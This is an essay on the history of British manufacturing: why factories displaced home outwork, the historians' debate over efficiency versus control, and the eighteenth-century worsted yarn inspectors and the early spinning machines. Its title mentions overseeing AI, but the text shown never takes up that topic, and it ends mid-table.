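# Why factories replaced home production, and what the history suggests about overseeing AI

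## Home production, factories and the dispute over why factories won

In the middle of the eighteenth century most British manufacturing took place in workers' homes. A merchant bought wool, cotton or iron, handed it out to families in villages and small towns, and paid them for each length of cloth or batch of nails they brought back. Historians call this the putting-out system and call its workers outworkers. Between about 1770 and 1850 factories displaced much of it, starting with cotton spinning.

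The change was slow and uneven across trades, as Mokyr (2001) describes in *The Rise and Fall of the Factory System*. In 1760 nearly all cotton workers worked at home. By 1800 Britain had around 900 cotton-spinning factories, a third of them with more than 50 workers, and by the early 1830s the average Manchester mill had about 400. Handloom weavers, however, prospered at home until power looms spread in the 1820s, and linen weavers used hand looms well into the second half of the century. Small workshops remained the norm in the metal trades of Sheffield and Birmingham. Some large plants predated the change, such as Thomas Lombe's silk mill in Derby, which dated from 1718 and had 300 workers on five storeys.

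Historians agree less about why factories replaced home production than about when. Some economic historians hold that power-driven machines made goods so cheaply that home workers could not compete. Others hold that the machines mattered less than gathering workers in one building, where an owner could watch them and punish those who came late or slowed down. The argument had attracted little notice until the economist Marglin (1974), in *What Do Bosses Do?*, claimed that employers had brought workers together to control them, with no gain in technique. The historian Landes (1986), in *What Do Bosses Really Do?*, replied that this misread the history, and their exchange has shaped the debate since.

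### A week of outwork

According to *Factory Discipline* (Clark, 2003), outworkers usually carried their finished goods to the manufacturer's warehouse on Saturday and collected their pay, which was set by the piece. Only a piece rate suited this work, because a merchant could not know how many hours a weaver in another village had spent at her loom.

The worker then had Saturday evening and Sunday off, and many people also took Monday off, a custom they called honouring St Monday. Work picked up on Tuesday or Wednesday. Thursday and Friday were long days, and a weaver who wanted to finish a whole warp (the lengthwise threads on a loom) by pay time might work through Friday night. If there was a wedding or a hanging to see, the weaver could stop work and make up the hours later.

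Records of 120 home workers over 16 weeks in 1845 show how irregular their output was. Clark calculates that an individual's weekly output varied by about 54 per cent of its average, while the group's total varied by about 7 per cent. If swings in orders had been the cause, the workers' output would have risen and fallen together. Most of the variation must have come from the workers themselves, though plenty of others in the same trades earned much the same every week.

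Manufacturers wanted steadier work but had only one modest way to encourage it, which was to charge a weekly fee to anyone who kept materials past the agreed time. In effect, the worker paid for the money tied up in unfinished goods. But workers could avoid the fee by taking no materials that week and going harvesting instead.

Still, the system suited merchants well. Langlois, in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation in the Transition to the Factory*, puts cheap labour first among its advantages. Farm work is seasonal, so country families had idle months when they could work for merchants, and because they grew some of their own food they could accept lower wages than townspeople. Urban guild rules did not apply to them. Tools were cheap and often belonged to the workers, so merchants had hardly any fixed costs to cover when they gave out less work in a slump. The system could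 also grow large. In early eighteenth-century Lancashire, a couple of manufacturers each employed more than 2,000 outworkers.

The putting-out system coped less well with a boom. Before the new spinning machines, one hand loom used the yarn of at least five spinners, so whenever demand for cloth rose, merchants had to look further afield for spinning families. Some workers responded to better pay by working less. Landes had argued in an earlier book that the system was near its limits by the last quarter of the century. Others doubt this because the labour force was growing, transport was getting cheaper, and putting-out was still expanding in many trades after the Napoleonic Wars. Merchants also found it hard to check work done in scattered homes, and outworkers sometimes kept part of the material for themselves.

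### Workshops and factories

The workshop was a middle form between the cottage and the factory, a shared workplace where people rented space or machines, or earned piece rates, and largely set their own hours. Some workshops held as many as 200 workers and stayed open 16 or 17 hours a day. Clark quotes one large lock manufacturer as saying that his people "came when they had a mind - went when they had a mind". Owners who lived on rents had little reason to care what workers did all day. A knitting frame worth 120 shillings earned its owner a shilling a week in rent, a gross return of about 43 per cent a year, whether the knitter was fast or slow.

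Contemporaries often called such places factories, which makes the term confusing. Langlois considers three features that might define a factory: expensive machinery, many workers in one place, and close supervision of the work. He rejects machinery because including it in the definition would prejudge why factories won, and because factories survived after small electric motors removed the need for a central engine. The number of workers is also inadequate as a definition, since the Arsenal of Venice gathered crowds of workers centuries earlier without resembling a British cotton mill. The remaining feature is supervision. A factory employer controlled workers' hours and conduct and watched them work (process monitoring), whereas a putting-out merchant judged only the finished article (output inspection). Historians use the term "factory discipline" for fixed hours and rules enforced by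 fines, lockouts or dismissal.

Langlois arranges the possibilities in a small table, given here with the workshop added.

| | Workers together | Workers dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Process monitoring | Factory | (empty) |
| Output inspection | Inside contracting; workshop | Putting-out |

Under inside contracting, an owner provided the premises, and often the machines and power, while a contractor delivered goods at an agreed price and managed his own helpers. The master spinners of Lancashire worked this way, on machines that belonged to the mill. To pay by the hour, an employer had to be able to observe the hours worked, and Mokyr knows of no nineteenth-century trade that paid people this way for work at home.

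In cottages, the head of the household supervised the work, assigning tasks to spouse, children and the occasional hired hand. Supervision therefore existed before factories, which moved it from the head of the family to the owner and his overseers.

### Machines or organisation, efficiency or exploitation

The explanations differ on whether new machines or a new organisation of work brought the factory about. They also differ on whether factories won by getting more from the same inputs (efficiency) or by transferring income from workers to owners (exploitation). Langlois chooses one writer to represent each of the four possible combinations, adding Karl Marx and the economist Oliver Williamson to the two already introduced.

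| | Organisation | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Williamson (1980) | Landes (1986) |
| Exploitation | Marglin (1974) | Marx (1867) |

In Marx's account, in the first volume of *Capital*, an employer pays the going wage for a day of a worker's time, which covers little more than subsistence, and his profit depends on how much labour he can get out of that day. Hand production limited this because a day has only so many hours and skilled workers, who were hard to replace, did much as they pleased. Machinery eased both limits. Each hour yielded more, the engine set the pace, and owners could defeat strikes more easily when their machines needed little skill. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, stresses that for Marx the machine itself was the instrument of control. The division of labour had prepared the way for the machine by reducing each job to motions simple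 enough for a mechanism to copy.

Marglin agreed that factories exploited workers but rejected machinery as the reason they won. By his strict definition of efficiency, a method is technically superior only if it yields more output from the same inputs, including workers' effort. By that standard, he argued, even the fine division of tasks under putting-out had brought no gain. It served the merchant because an outworker who knew one stage could not make and sell a whole product, while the merchant alone knew where to buy materials and find customers. Outworkers still controlled when and how hard they worked, and the factory took that control away. Some early factories used the same jennies and hand looms as the cottages nearby, so new techniques could not account for their success. Marglin wrote that "discipline and supervision could and did reduce costs without being technologically superior".

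Williamson agreed that organisation came before machinery but thought the result was benign. He compared ways of organising work by their transaction costs, meaning the costs of arranging, checking and enforcing an exchange rather than of production. When work was scattered across homes, workers lost or stole materials, goods had to be moved from house to house between stages, half-finished stock piled up, and faults were found late. Bringing the work under one roof reduced all of these costs. Owners could also see which improvements would be profitable. On his account, if competition favours the cheapest arrangement, factories had to win, and their success need not have made anyone worse off.

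Landes starts from the advantages of putting-out. It gave merchants cheap labour and no buildings to maintain, and although he accepts that they had trouble controlling outworkers, he argues that this had never been enough to make them give the system up. In his view, only powered machinery could outweigh the cost advantage of cottage production. What made the factory successful was "not the wish, but the muscle". He adds that early mill owners did not depend on the pauper children whom many of them used, because the carding machine, the water frame and the mule were so far ahead of hand labour that owners could have paid free workers' wages and still made money. He also observes that large workshops without engines in the West Country woollen trade were nearly always attached to stages of production that used power or heat, and that they held jennies of eighty spindles, which cottage workers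 could not afford.

### Langlois's argument from growing markets

Langlois thinks Landes is closest to the truth but finds the cause in the market. He argues that by the late eighteenth century demand for textiles was growing predictably. When a maker can count on selling thousands of identical pieces, workers no longer need to adapt each one, so it becomes profitable to split the job into simple tasks and build some of the decisions into equipment. His example is the jig, a guide that holds a metal plate and shows where to drill. The toolmaker works out once where the holes go on every plate, so the mechanic no longer has to measure and think before drilling each one. Jigs and similar machines cost the same however few pieces they turn out, so they suit only large volumes. Higher output therefore led makers to invest more in fixed equipment, which made idle workers expensive.

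A formula that he takes from Clark makes the last step exact. Suppose a worker supplies effort *e* in a week, each unit of effort is worth *v* to the firm, and the machinery the worker ties up costs *F* a week. The most the firm can pay is then

*w = v·e − F*

In an invented example, *v* is 1 shilling and *F* is zero with hand tools, so raising effort from 15 units to 20 raises the worker's value from 15 shillings to 20, or by a third. With a machine, *v* is 2 shillings and *F* is 15. The same increase in effort now raises the worker's value from 15 shillings to 25, or by two thirds, and a worker who manages only 7 units costs the firm money. Marx quotes a cotton manufacturer named Ashworth making a similar point. Ashworth said that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill idles £100,000 of capital.

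This explains why an owner of costly machines would want more effort, but not why he would need to supervise anyone. He could rent out the machine at *F* and pay *v* for each unit of work, which would give the worker a strong incentive to keep it busy. The owners of knitting workshops did roughly this. Langlois recognizes the problem and considers the possible answers. One is that supervision makes sense when several people produce something jointly and nobody can tell how much each contributed, but a textile worker's output was easy to count. Another is that workers may have kept to a customary level of effort that no piece rate would change. Clark argues that workers wanted the higher earnings but could not keep themselves working hard enough without discipline.

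Langlois himself leans towards training as the explanation. The mills needed people who came at regular hours, worked accurately and took care of machinery that was not theirs. Outworkers often worked as hard as factory hands, but they chafed at the regularity. He compares the mills to the American South after the Civil War, where farm workers commonly started under close supervision and later became unsupervised sharecroppers. The comparison fits British mills poorly. If overseers were mainly teachers, owners would probably have relaxed the rules for experienced hands, yet in the 1890s 21 of 32 Belfast linen mills still locked out piece-rate workers who came a few minutes late.

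Mokyr gives a more durable reason. A piece rate rewards quantity, so it gives workers no reason to take care of the machine and some reason to skimp on finish where the employer will not notice. The more expensive the machine, the more its owner loses when workers neglect it, so he may want to watch how they work even when he can count exactly what they produce.

### Why workers did not hire the machines

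Landes opens his article by asking why, if employers contributed nothing, as Marglin held, workers did not hire the machines and the expertise themselves and keep the profit. The economist Paul Samuelson had put the point more abstractly some years earlier, arguing that in a perfectly competitive market it makes no difference who hires whom, so one may as well "have labour hire capital".

Some workers did this. Knitters rented their frames, and small woollen clothiers in the West Riding of Yorkshire jointly ran company mills. They used the mills' powered machinery for the stages that no household could manage and did the rest of the work at home. The idea was therefore known and plausible, which leaves the question of why it did not spread to cotton spinning and the other trades where factories took over.

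Credit partly explains why outworkers did not set up mills themselves. Berg points out that a merchant who gave out materials was also lending, and that many outworkers who were free in principle to deal elsewhere owed him too much to leave. A family in debt to its employer could hardly finance a mill, a problem that Samuelson's assumption of a perfectly competitive market excludes. Langlois reports another obstacle identified by the economist Axel Leijonhufvud. When ten people each perform one stage of production and own the tool for it, any of them can threaten to halt the work by taking the tool home, and can demand a larger share for staying. Having one person own all the tools removes that threat. But the owner need not supervise anyone, so this explains why there were capitalists better than it explains why there were overseers.

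In his later *Knowledge and Power* (1984), Marglin still traced the minute division of labour to control, but he conceded that the capitalist's real contribution was organising ability. He added that this ability was needed only because capitalists had imposed a form of production that required it. Landes noticed the concession, which is a large one. To support what remains of his thesis, Marglin needs a case in which workers without bosses made the same goods as cheaply. The Yorkshire clothiers are the best candidates. By Berg's account, they held out until the last quarter of the nineteenth century, a long time for a supposedly inferior system. They then lost to changing markets, stiffer competition and the concentration of finance, as the community ties that had supported them also weakened.

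Competition among employers is harder for Marglin to explain. In 1838 the parish of Manchester had 182 working cotton mills, and Clark estimates that a cotton worker there could walk to at least 100 of them. Because workers disliked discipline, a mill owner who dropped it should have had his pick of the labour force, and he would have lost nothing if discipline had no value to him. Yet by the middle of the century no textile factory was run without it. Discipline must therefore have benefited the firms that used it, though this does not show whether it produced more from the same effort or simply made people work harder.

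### Why putting-out lasted for centuries

The efficiency explanations do not easily account for the timing of the change. Outworkers had pilfered wool and spoiled cloth for as long as merchants had been putting out work. Mokyr objects that if factories were a cheaper way to prevent this, it is strange that home production survived for centuries. The objection is strongest against Williamson. Merchants could allow for theft by, for example, paying lower rates. They set up workshops where the material was exceptionally valuable, as with Spanish wool, and Langlois infers from the rarity of such workshops that for most goods the losses were smaller than the savings on labour from home production. He thinks transaction-cost theorists tend to leave out production costs.

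Marglin faces the same difficulty, though it is less often noted, because merchants in 1650 presumably wanted control as much as mill owners did in 1820. He answers that the success of putting-out created problems of discipline and theft, which owners then solved by gathering workers together. Langlois makes a similar but more careful argument that the size of these losses mattered less than how fast they grew once demand for yarn rose sharply.

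A mill owner with bad methods goes bankrupt, but a household with bad methods only becomes poorer, and Mokyr notes that competition weeded out inefficient households very slowly. A household's survival is therefore little proof that its methods were good. This helps explain why individual cottages lasted so long, but it explains less about why the whole system did, because the merchants above them competed with one another, and any of them could have rented a barn and hired an overseer.

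Landes's view that technology drove the change fits the dates best, since the machines arrived when the factories did. The earlier workshops are harder for him to explain. In wool, pottery, the metal trades, handloom weaving and framework knitting, employers brought workers together to use practically the same techniques they had used at home. Mokyr, who also believes that technology drove the change, accepts that mechanisation and centralisation do not match as closely as a purely mechanical account requires. Distinguishing workshops from factories explains part of the mismatch, because many of these workshops put people in one building but imposed little discipline. They are evidence that people would work in one place without engines, but only weak evidence that they would also have accepted factory hours.

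### Berg's objection to both sides

Berg criticises Marglin and Landes for each treating one part of the putting-out system as the whole. Marglin's outworker is a formerly independent craftsman whom a single merchant has trapped through specialisation and debt. Landes drew on clock- and watchmaking, where workers specialised and the most enterprising became merchants. Both situations existed. In 1655 the nailers of the West Midlands were calling their ironmongers "Egyptian Taskmasters", while in eighteenth-century Lancashire a man named Hulme began by collecting calicoes with a one-horse cart and ended with as many wagons as his business needed.

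She argues that the supply of labour decided how free outworkers were. The East Midlands had more workers than work, and framework knitters there suffered some of the harshest terms in the country. Labour was scarcer in the early Lancashire cotton trade, and outworkers under formally the same system had some bargaining power with the middlemen. Knowing that someone was an outworker is therefore little guide to how free he was.

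Berg also criticises how Marglin and Landes treat technology. She argues that Marglin concentrated on the factory and treated technology as a neutral outside force, so he missed the control that Marx had seen in the machine. Landes, in her view, wrote as if technology advanced by its own momentum, with nobody resisting it or choosing its direction. She argues that putting-out did not have to end in the factory, since it could also lead to artisan industry or sweated labour. The historians Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin had gone further, describing small, adaptable firms as a viable alternative that Europe abandoned. Berg doubts this, noting that Sheffield's "little masters" multiplied in bad times, when merchants dictated their terms. Her emphasis on local conditions is persuasive about the variety of outwork, but it explains less well why so many different places ended up with textile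 factories.

### Profit, productivity and workers' welfare

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: what made factories profitable, what made them productive, and whether the people in them were better off. Suppose a weaver at home works 50 hours and finishes 10 pieces of cloth. A factory owner then installs an identical loom and has her work 65 hours, in which she finishes 13 pieces. Output per worker has risen by 30 per cent, but output per hour has not changed. The owner benefits because he spreads the cost of the loom over more cloth. Whether the weaver gains depends on her pay for the extra 15 hours and on what those hours were worth to her.

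Marglin and Landes are partly answering different questions about whether factories were superior. Marglin's claim that they were not technically superior is about productivity, so evidence that they made money does not count against it. In Berg's reading, Landes uses "efficiency" to mean doing the job at a lower cost, which includes using cheaper inputs. A mill that replaced a man with a child at lower wages would be more efficient by Landes's definition, but not necessarily technically superior by Marglin's.

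Welfare is the hardest of the three to settle. Mokyr gives two reasons for caution about the usual argument that workers must have preferred the mills because they entered them by choice and for higher pay. First, an outworker could choose almost any combination of income and leisure, while the mill offered only one, so a person could earn more there and still be worse off. Second, the mills drove down the price of yarn and cloth, so merchants paid less for the same goods made by hand. A family that would once have refused the mill might then enter it because cottage work no longer fed them. They chose freely from the options left, but might still have preferred that the mills had never come. By 1850 most cottage work of this kind had gone.

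Some workers did not choose to work in the mills. In 1796, for example, the mill owner Samuel Oldknow took seventy children from the parish of Clerkenwell. But many mills paid more than other work did, and some provided housing or schooling. Cheaper cloth also benefited everyone who bought it, including mill workers. Historians still disagree about how much real wages rose in these decades, so the wage record cannot settle the question either.

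### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are more than rival descriptions of the same mills only if they lead to different predictions about where factories should appear and what should happen inside them.

| Explanation | Factories should appear | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marx | Where machines take over the worker's pace and skill | Strict discipline spreads widely before such machines exist |
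| Marglin | Where owners can gain control of hours and effort, even with cottage tools | Factories with cottage tools fail, or output rises with no extra effort |
| Williamson | Where materials are valuable, stages many and faults hard to detect | Merchants control theft cheaply at a distance, or trades with many stages do without discipline |
| Landes | Where powered machines beat hand methods, and not before | Unpowered factories thrive, or powered machines pay their way in homes |
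| Langlois | Where large, steady sales justify costly equipment | Owners of costly equipment leave workers unwatched and prosper |

A typical cotton mill of the 1830s had an engine, overseers, a long chain of processes and a huge market, so it fits every row and can't help us choose between the explanations. The informative cases have only some of these features, such as a machine small enough for a cottage that owners also put into factories, or a steam engine that drove looms in weavers' own houses.

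## Worsted spinners and their inspectors, 1764 to 1791

Worsted spinning in the north of England had a growing market and a serious fraud problem, but it had no powered machines until the end of the eighteenth century. The spinners worked in thousands of homes, where manufacturers could not watch them. From 1764 the leading manufacturers paid inspectors to travel round and check the yarn. The results show how well employers could control outwork from a distance, and whether cheating cost them enough to make them move production into factories.

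### How spinners gave short measure

Worsted is a cloth made from long wool, which combers straighten before it is spun. Most of the spinners were women paid by the piece, according to *Spinners and the Law* (Styles, 2013). In 1774 spinners outnumbered Yorkshire's combers and weavers by more than three to one, so manufacturers had to look for them far from the weaving towns. By 1790 firms around Bradford and Halifax were sending wool forty or fifty miles, to mid-Cheshire and Swaledale, where agents, often shopkeepers, handed it out.

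A manufacturer gave out wool by weight and specified the yarn's fineness as a length per pound. The spinner measured it herself by winding her yarn on a reel. In Yorkshire one turn of the reel usually took up a yard of yarn, called a thread, and 560 threads made a hank. The yarn's count was the number of hanks in a pound. A Yorkshire maker of shalloons, a fairly coarse clothing fabric, might need counts from 18 to 36. Finer yarn was harder to spin, and in the early 1770s the rate for a count of 24 was about 25 per cent higher than for 18.

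Employers therefore paid for a length that the spinner measured herself, and she could falsify it in two ways. False reeling meant winding fewer than 560 threads on a proper reel. Short reeling meant using a reel that was less than a yard round. On one day in June 1785, magistrates in south-west Lancashire convicted one woman of each offence. Betty Dagnell, the wife of a Prescot labourer, had used a proper reel, but her hank was 35 yards short. Ellen Atherton, a widow from nearby Huyton, had used an undersized reel, and her hank was 15 yards short.

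Dagnell's shortfall was a sixteenth of the hank, or about 6 per cent. Suppose she had a pound of wool to spin into 24 hanks and made every hank short by the same amount. She would return 12,600 yards of yarn instead of 13,440. If she spun it to the right fineness, she would use only 15 ounces of wool and could keep the last ounce. If she used the whole pound, the yarn would be coarser, with a true count of 22.5, and she would have spun 840 yards less for the same pay. An employer who weighed the bundle and counted the hanks would notice the missing ounce, but he would miss the coarser yarn because the 24 hanks would weigh exactly a pound. To discover that fraud, someone had to count the threads in a hank and measure the length of each.

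Makers of woollen cloth, which uses shorter wool, worried much less about this. They fulled their cloth, which raised a nap and hid the threads, and they often paid spinners by weight. They complained mainly that spinners stole raw wool. In a pure worsted the threads stayed visible, so yarn of the wrong thickness spoiled the look of the cloth. After 1750 Yorkshire manufacturers began moving from coarse shalloons to finer and more elaborate fabrics, and bad yarn became a bigger problem for them.

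### Why employers seldom prosecuted

A spinner who kept some of the wool was not a thief under English common law, because her employer had willingly given her possession of it. He could sue her for damages, but a suit made little sense over a few ounces of wool worth pence. Parliament therefore passed a series of statutes that let Justices of the Peace, the local magistrates, decide such cases quickly and cheaply. The first to cover false and short reeling, in 1609, applied to worsted manufacturers in six Essex towns. A national Act in 1703 set a fine of double the damages, or a whipping and fourteen days' hard labour for anyone who could not pay. From 1749 magistrates could order the whipping and hard labour without first offering a fine, though Styles doubts that this changed much in practice.

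Employers rarely used these harsh penalties. A dispute at Norwich in the 1690s shows why. The city's weavers bought their yarn from separate firms of woolcombers and yarnmakers, who gave out wool to spinners across East Anglia. The yarnmakers told Parliament that they had too many spinners to check all the yarn, and that dismissing a cheat was useless because another master would hire her. The weavers answered that checking was easy and that the yarnmakers were knowingly allowing the fraud.

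Styles finds some truth on both sides. The yarnmakers could probably have checked more yarn than they did, but while yarn was scarce they could sell short hanks as readily as full ones, and the weavers bore the consequences. Spinners were scarce too, so a yarnmaker who prosecuted one risked losing others to his competitors.

### Inspectors paid by subscription

False reeling became a public complaint in Yorkshire in 1764, after several years of rapid growth had made spinners hard to find. Well-connected manufacturers and merchants formed a private association, and its members' subscriptions paid for prosecutions and for at least two salaried inspectors to find offenders. The founders probably took the idea from Scotland, where a public board employed inspectors to check linen yarn on sale. The *York Courant* reported eighteen convictions in 1764 and 1765, almost certainly a fraction of the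 total.

East Anglia's woolcombers and yarnmakers copied the scheme in 1768, but only because the Norwich weaving firms insisted. The firms had more bargaining power than the weavers of the 1690s, partly because they could buy yarn from Ireland, which supplied about a sixth of the city's yarn by the 1770s. The *Norwich Mercury* reported no convictions in 1767, eighteen in 1769 and twenty-seven in 1770.

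In Yorkshire, meanwhile, the association was falling apart. If spinners generally gave full measure, every manufacturer benefited, whether or not he subscribed, so a manufacturer could save his subscription and let the others pay. He could also attract spinners by accepting short hanks without complaint, though on Dagnell's figures, paying full price for a short hank added nearly 7 per cent to the cost of each yard of yarn. As more firms did this, those that still prosecuted were more likely to lose their spinners. By 1776 inspection had collapsed. The *Leeds Intelligencer* explained that manufacturers were afraid to prosecute because the spinners would turn against them and work for someone else.

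The East Anglian scheme survived because yarnmakers there had customers who demanded good yarn and could buy it elsewhere, and because they were less likely than yarnmakers in Yorkshire to run short of spinners if they prosecuted. The Essex industry had been declining for decades, and the Norwich industry had stopped growing. This fits Berg's argument that the supply of labour decided how much freedom outworkers had. The comparison with Yorkshire is imperfect evidence, since the two regions also organised their industries differently. The change within East Anglia is stronger evidence, because its yarnmakers had tolerated the same fraud in the previous century, when spinners were scarce.

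### Why East Anglia reduced the penalties

In 1774 the Members of Parliament for Norwich, Norfolk and Suffolk secured an Act that made the penalties for false and short reeling much lighter. A first offence now brought a fine of five shillings instead of a whipping or hard labour. According to the preamble, the old penalties were so severe that they discouraged prosecutions and kept honest people from taking up spinning.

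A light penalty can deter people if they are likely enough to incur it. If inspectors caught one false hank in twenty (an invented figure), a penalty of five shillings, or sixty pence, would cost the spinner an average of three pence per fraud, which might be more than the wool she gained was worth. Before there were inspectors, the chance of punishment was so small that only a frightening penalty could have had much effect, and employers were reluctant to inflict one and hardly ever did. Regular inspection let them rely on frequent, mild penalties instead.

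Inspection was probably not the only reason for the change. Between 1750 and 1800 English courts stopped whipping women in public for any crime, and the Act of 1774 followed that trend.

### The Act of 1777

The founders of the failed Yorkshire association turned to Parliament for a scheme that no manufacturer could leave. The first Worsted Act, passed in 1777, covered Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire. Under it, a general meeting of worsted manufacturers elected a committee, which nominated inspectors and directed their work. Magistrates licensed the inspectors.

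Worsted manufacturers used a great deal of soap and could claim a refund, called a drawback, on the excise duty they had paid on it. The Act took the inspectors' salaries and the committee's expenses out of this refund, so even manufacturers who disliked the inspectors paid for them. These manufacturers also became much less able to attract spinners by promising to overlook short hanks, because an inspector answered to the committee and could prosecute the spinners himself.

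Similar Acts followed for Suffolk in 1784, for a group of counties in and around the East Midlands in 1785, and for Norfolk and Norwich in 1791. By then the system covered nearly a third of the counties of England. The later Acts had different causes from the first. Spinning was declining in these counties, and several of them already had subscription schemes that seem to have worked. Styles suggests that the reasons for the later Acts were the secure funding they provided and growing competition from Yorkshire.

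### What the convictions measure

Convictions for false and short reeling of worsted yarn rose sharply. Cheshire had eight in the five years from 1770 to 1774 and an average of fifty-six a year from 1778 to 1782, thirty-five times the earlier rate. The West Riding of Yorkshire, where the records are less complete, had well over two hundred in 1780 alone.

Spinners had surely not begun to cheat thirty-five times as often. The number of convictions depends on four things:

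*convictions = frauds × share detected × share prosecuted × share convicted*

The Act was meant to raise the second and third of these, so convictions could rise even while fraud fell. Suppose Cheshire spinners committed 2,000 frauds a year before the Act and one in a thousand led to a conviction, for two convictions a year. If inspectors then raised the rate to one in twenty, and this frightened spinners into cheating half as often, there would be fifty convictions a year from 1,000 frauds.

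The low number of convictions in the early 1770s is misleading in the same way. Manufacturers in those years were overlooking fraud to keep their spinners, so fraud may well have been most common when convictions were fewest. Counting the threads in a random sample of hanks each year would have been a better measure. Without such counts, we can tell from the convictions that the inspectors were active, but not whether the yarn improved.

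### Did embezzlement lead to factories?

The dates in the worsted industry count against Marglin's claim that embezzlement and poor discipline among outworkers led employers to set up factories. Employers were complaining of false and short reeling by the early seventeenth century, and for most of the next two hundred years they either tolerated it or tried to police it. Hand spinning then disappeared within years of powered spinning being introduced. Lancashire's cotton manufacturers had the same trouble with short hanks in the mid-eighteenth century, and it ended soon after the 1760s, when machines replaced the hand wheel.

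According to Langlois, the economic historian S. R. H. Jones argues that merchants expected a certain amount of embezzlement and allowed for it by paying lower rates, or by paying workers in goods instead of money. If every hank comes back a sixteenth short, a merchant who cuts his rate by a sixteenth gets the same amount of yarn for his money as before.

The worsted manufacturers' behaviour supports Jones only in part. Many of them tolerated fraud, and the industry grew in spite of it. But much of the damage in worsted was coarse or uneven yarn, which a lower rate could not fix. Manufacturers also could not easily cut rates when spinners were scarce, for the same reason that they could not easily prosecute. Lower pay may even have encouraged the fraud it was supposed to cover. Langlois cites Landes's view that outworkers embezzled largely in response to attempts to reduce their real piece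 rates. The manufacturers who asked Parliament for inspectors, and gave up part of a tax refund to pay them, evidently thought that paying spinners less to cover the losses was not enough.

*Resistance from the Margins* (Soderlund, 2006), a study of the Yorkshire spinners, gives Marglin some support. It describes spinners who regularly topped up their wages with wool and yarn, and argues that the limits of policing helped push manufacturers towards new machines and new ways of organising the work. Yorkshire had the greatest trouble enforcing the rules and also led the move to factory spinning, which fits this argument. But Yorkshire was also short of yarn, which was reason enough to want a spinning machine even if every spinner had been honest. Fraud may have hastened the change, but the Yorkshire evidence does not show that it would have brought factories without the machines.

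Factories did not end pilfering either. In *Law, factory discipline and 'theft'*, Godfrey (1999) rejects the assumption that overseers quickly stopped it in the Yorkshire textile mills. He finds that the criminal law remained a central means of combating it until the 1850s, after which mill owners added informal punishments. In a second article, *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour* (1999), he counts about 184 prosecutions a year under the Worsted Acts between 1844 and 1853. Owners and foremen called the inspectors into the mills to catch suspects, and the inspectors also searched workers' houses.

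These figures have the same weakness as the Cheshire convictions, so we cannot use them to judge whether mill hands stole more or less than cottage spinners had. They also concern stolen material, whereas false reeling was a fraud of measurement, which an owner could prevent more easily once the yarn was wound on his premises. The mill may have solved the problem of false reeling but not that of theft. Still, if owners needed outside inspectors to deal with theft decades after bringing the work indoors, preventing theft was probably not what made the mills worth building.

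### Who controlled the inspectors

The inspectors worked for the employers. The biggest manufacturers ran the committee, and spinners had no part in choosing it. The committee took its methods from the excise service, whose officers travelled regular circuits, kept detailed written records and had their own work checked. It thus supervised its inspectors closely, but to make sure they caught offenders. Inspectors who checked on employers came later, with the Factory Act of 1833.

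The committee could not try cases, so a spinner's best protection was the magistrate, who in the eighteenth century was often a rural landowner with some sympathy for cottage workers. Godfrey cites the historian Herbert Heaton, who found that magistrates dismissed many of the inspectors' cases, and that the committee kept printing summaries of the law and sending deputations to explain it to the magistrates. The law, however, favoured the prosecution. A second Act of 1777, on embezzlement in general, made it an offence merely to possess woollen or worsted goods whose ownership was in dispute.

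This protection weakened as manufacturers became magistrates. In the mid-nineteenth century mill owners made up 80 per cent of the magistrates at Bradford and East Morley, two of the courts that heard most of these cases. Judges had ruled that a magistrate should not try a case in which he had a direct financial interest, but a mill owner could still try another mill owner's workers. Between 1844 and 1876 the committee won 82.4 per cent of its prosecutions, while the conviction rate for simple larceny at Bradford in the late 1860s was 64 per cent. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because inspectors often caught workers with the material on them or hidden at home. Most of those convicted spent a month in prison, according to *Policing the Factory* (Godfrey and Cox, 2013), and employers dismissed many other workers without going to court. The inspectorate survived into the 1960s.

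Spinners had another defence, which before 1777 was probably more useful than any magistrate. They could take their work to a manufacturer who asked fewer questions, and in Yorkshire the threat of this had stopped prosecutions altogether. The Worsted Act made the threat much weaker, because a spinner who changed employers within the three counties was still subject to the same inspectors. She could escape them only by giving up worsted spinning, if she could find other work.

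## The spinning jenny and the water frame

While Yorkshire's worsted manufacturers were trying to stop short reeling, the cotton trade in neighbouring Lancashire acquired two machines that let one person spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves, a weaver at Oswaldtwistle near Blackburn, built the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented a spinning frame that became known as the water frame because water wheels drove it. By the early 1780s thousands of families had a jenny at home, but the water frame had become a mill machine.

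The water frame's history supports Landes's view that machinery created the factory if the machine was profitable only in a mill. But if it would have worked as well in a cottage and Arkwright kept it out of homes, then it became a factory machine because of its owner's decision, not because of the technology alone.

### How the two machines spun

To make cotton yarn, a spinner draws out a roving (a loose rope of fibres) and twists it so that the fibres hold together. At a hand wheel she drew out the roving with her fingers while a single spindle twisted it, then stopped to wind on the finished length. The jenny went through the same steps with several threads at once. A wooden clasp gripped the rovings in place of her fingers. She moved it away from the spindles to stretch the cotton, turned a wheel to twist the threads, and moved the clasp back as the yarn wound on. The soft yarn this produced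 suited weft, the threads that run across a cloth, but not warp.

The water frame stretched the cotton between pairs of rollers that turned at different speeds, a method Lewis Paul had invented in 1738. A spindle then twisted the thread and wound it onto a bobbin without stopping. The yarn was hard and strong enough for warps, which Lancashire weavers had until then usually made of linen. Because the parts kept turning, a person, a horse or a water wheel could drive them. The jenny's stop-and-start cycle was harder to power, and even the largest jennies remained hand machines.

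Hargreaves's first jenny had eight spindles. The version he patented in 1770 had sixteen and was about four feet long and wide. Parish overseers at Worsley and Swinton in Lancashire bought two jennies in the 1770s for 34 and 36 shillings, when a hand wheel for cotton cost about 2 shillings. Arkwright's prototype spun only four threads and his 1775 frame spun eight, according to the Science Museum Group's *Arkwright's Water Frame, 1775*, but later frames were much bigger. A mill full of them was a far larger investment than a jenny. Daniels records in *The early English cotton industry* that Arkwright insured his Manchester factory for £5,000 in 1785. That sum would have bought more than 2,800 cottage jennies, though many mills were surely worth less.

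*After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much each machine produced. Its figures count children who helped at the machine, but not the people who prepared the cotton. A cotton hank was 840 yards, 1.5 times as long as a worsted hank. The table includes the mule, which Samuel Crompton invented in about 1779 by combining the water frame's rollers with the jenny's moving carriage.

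| Machine | Spindles | Yarn count | Hanks per worker per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 1 | 16 | 8 |
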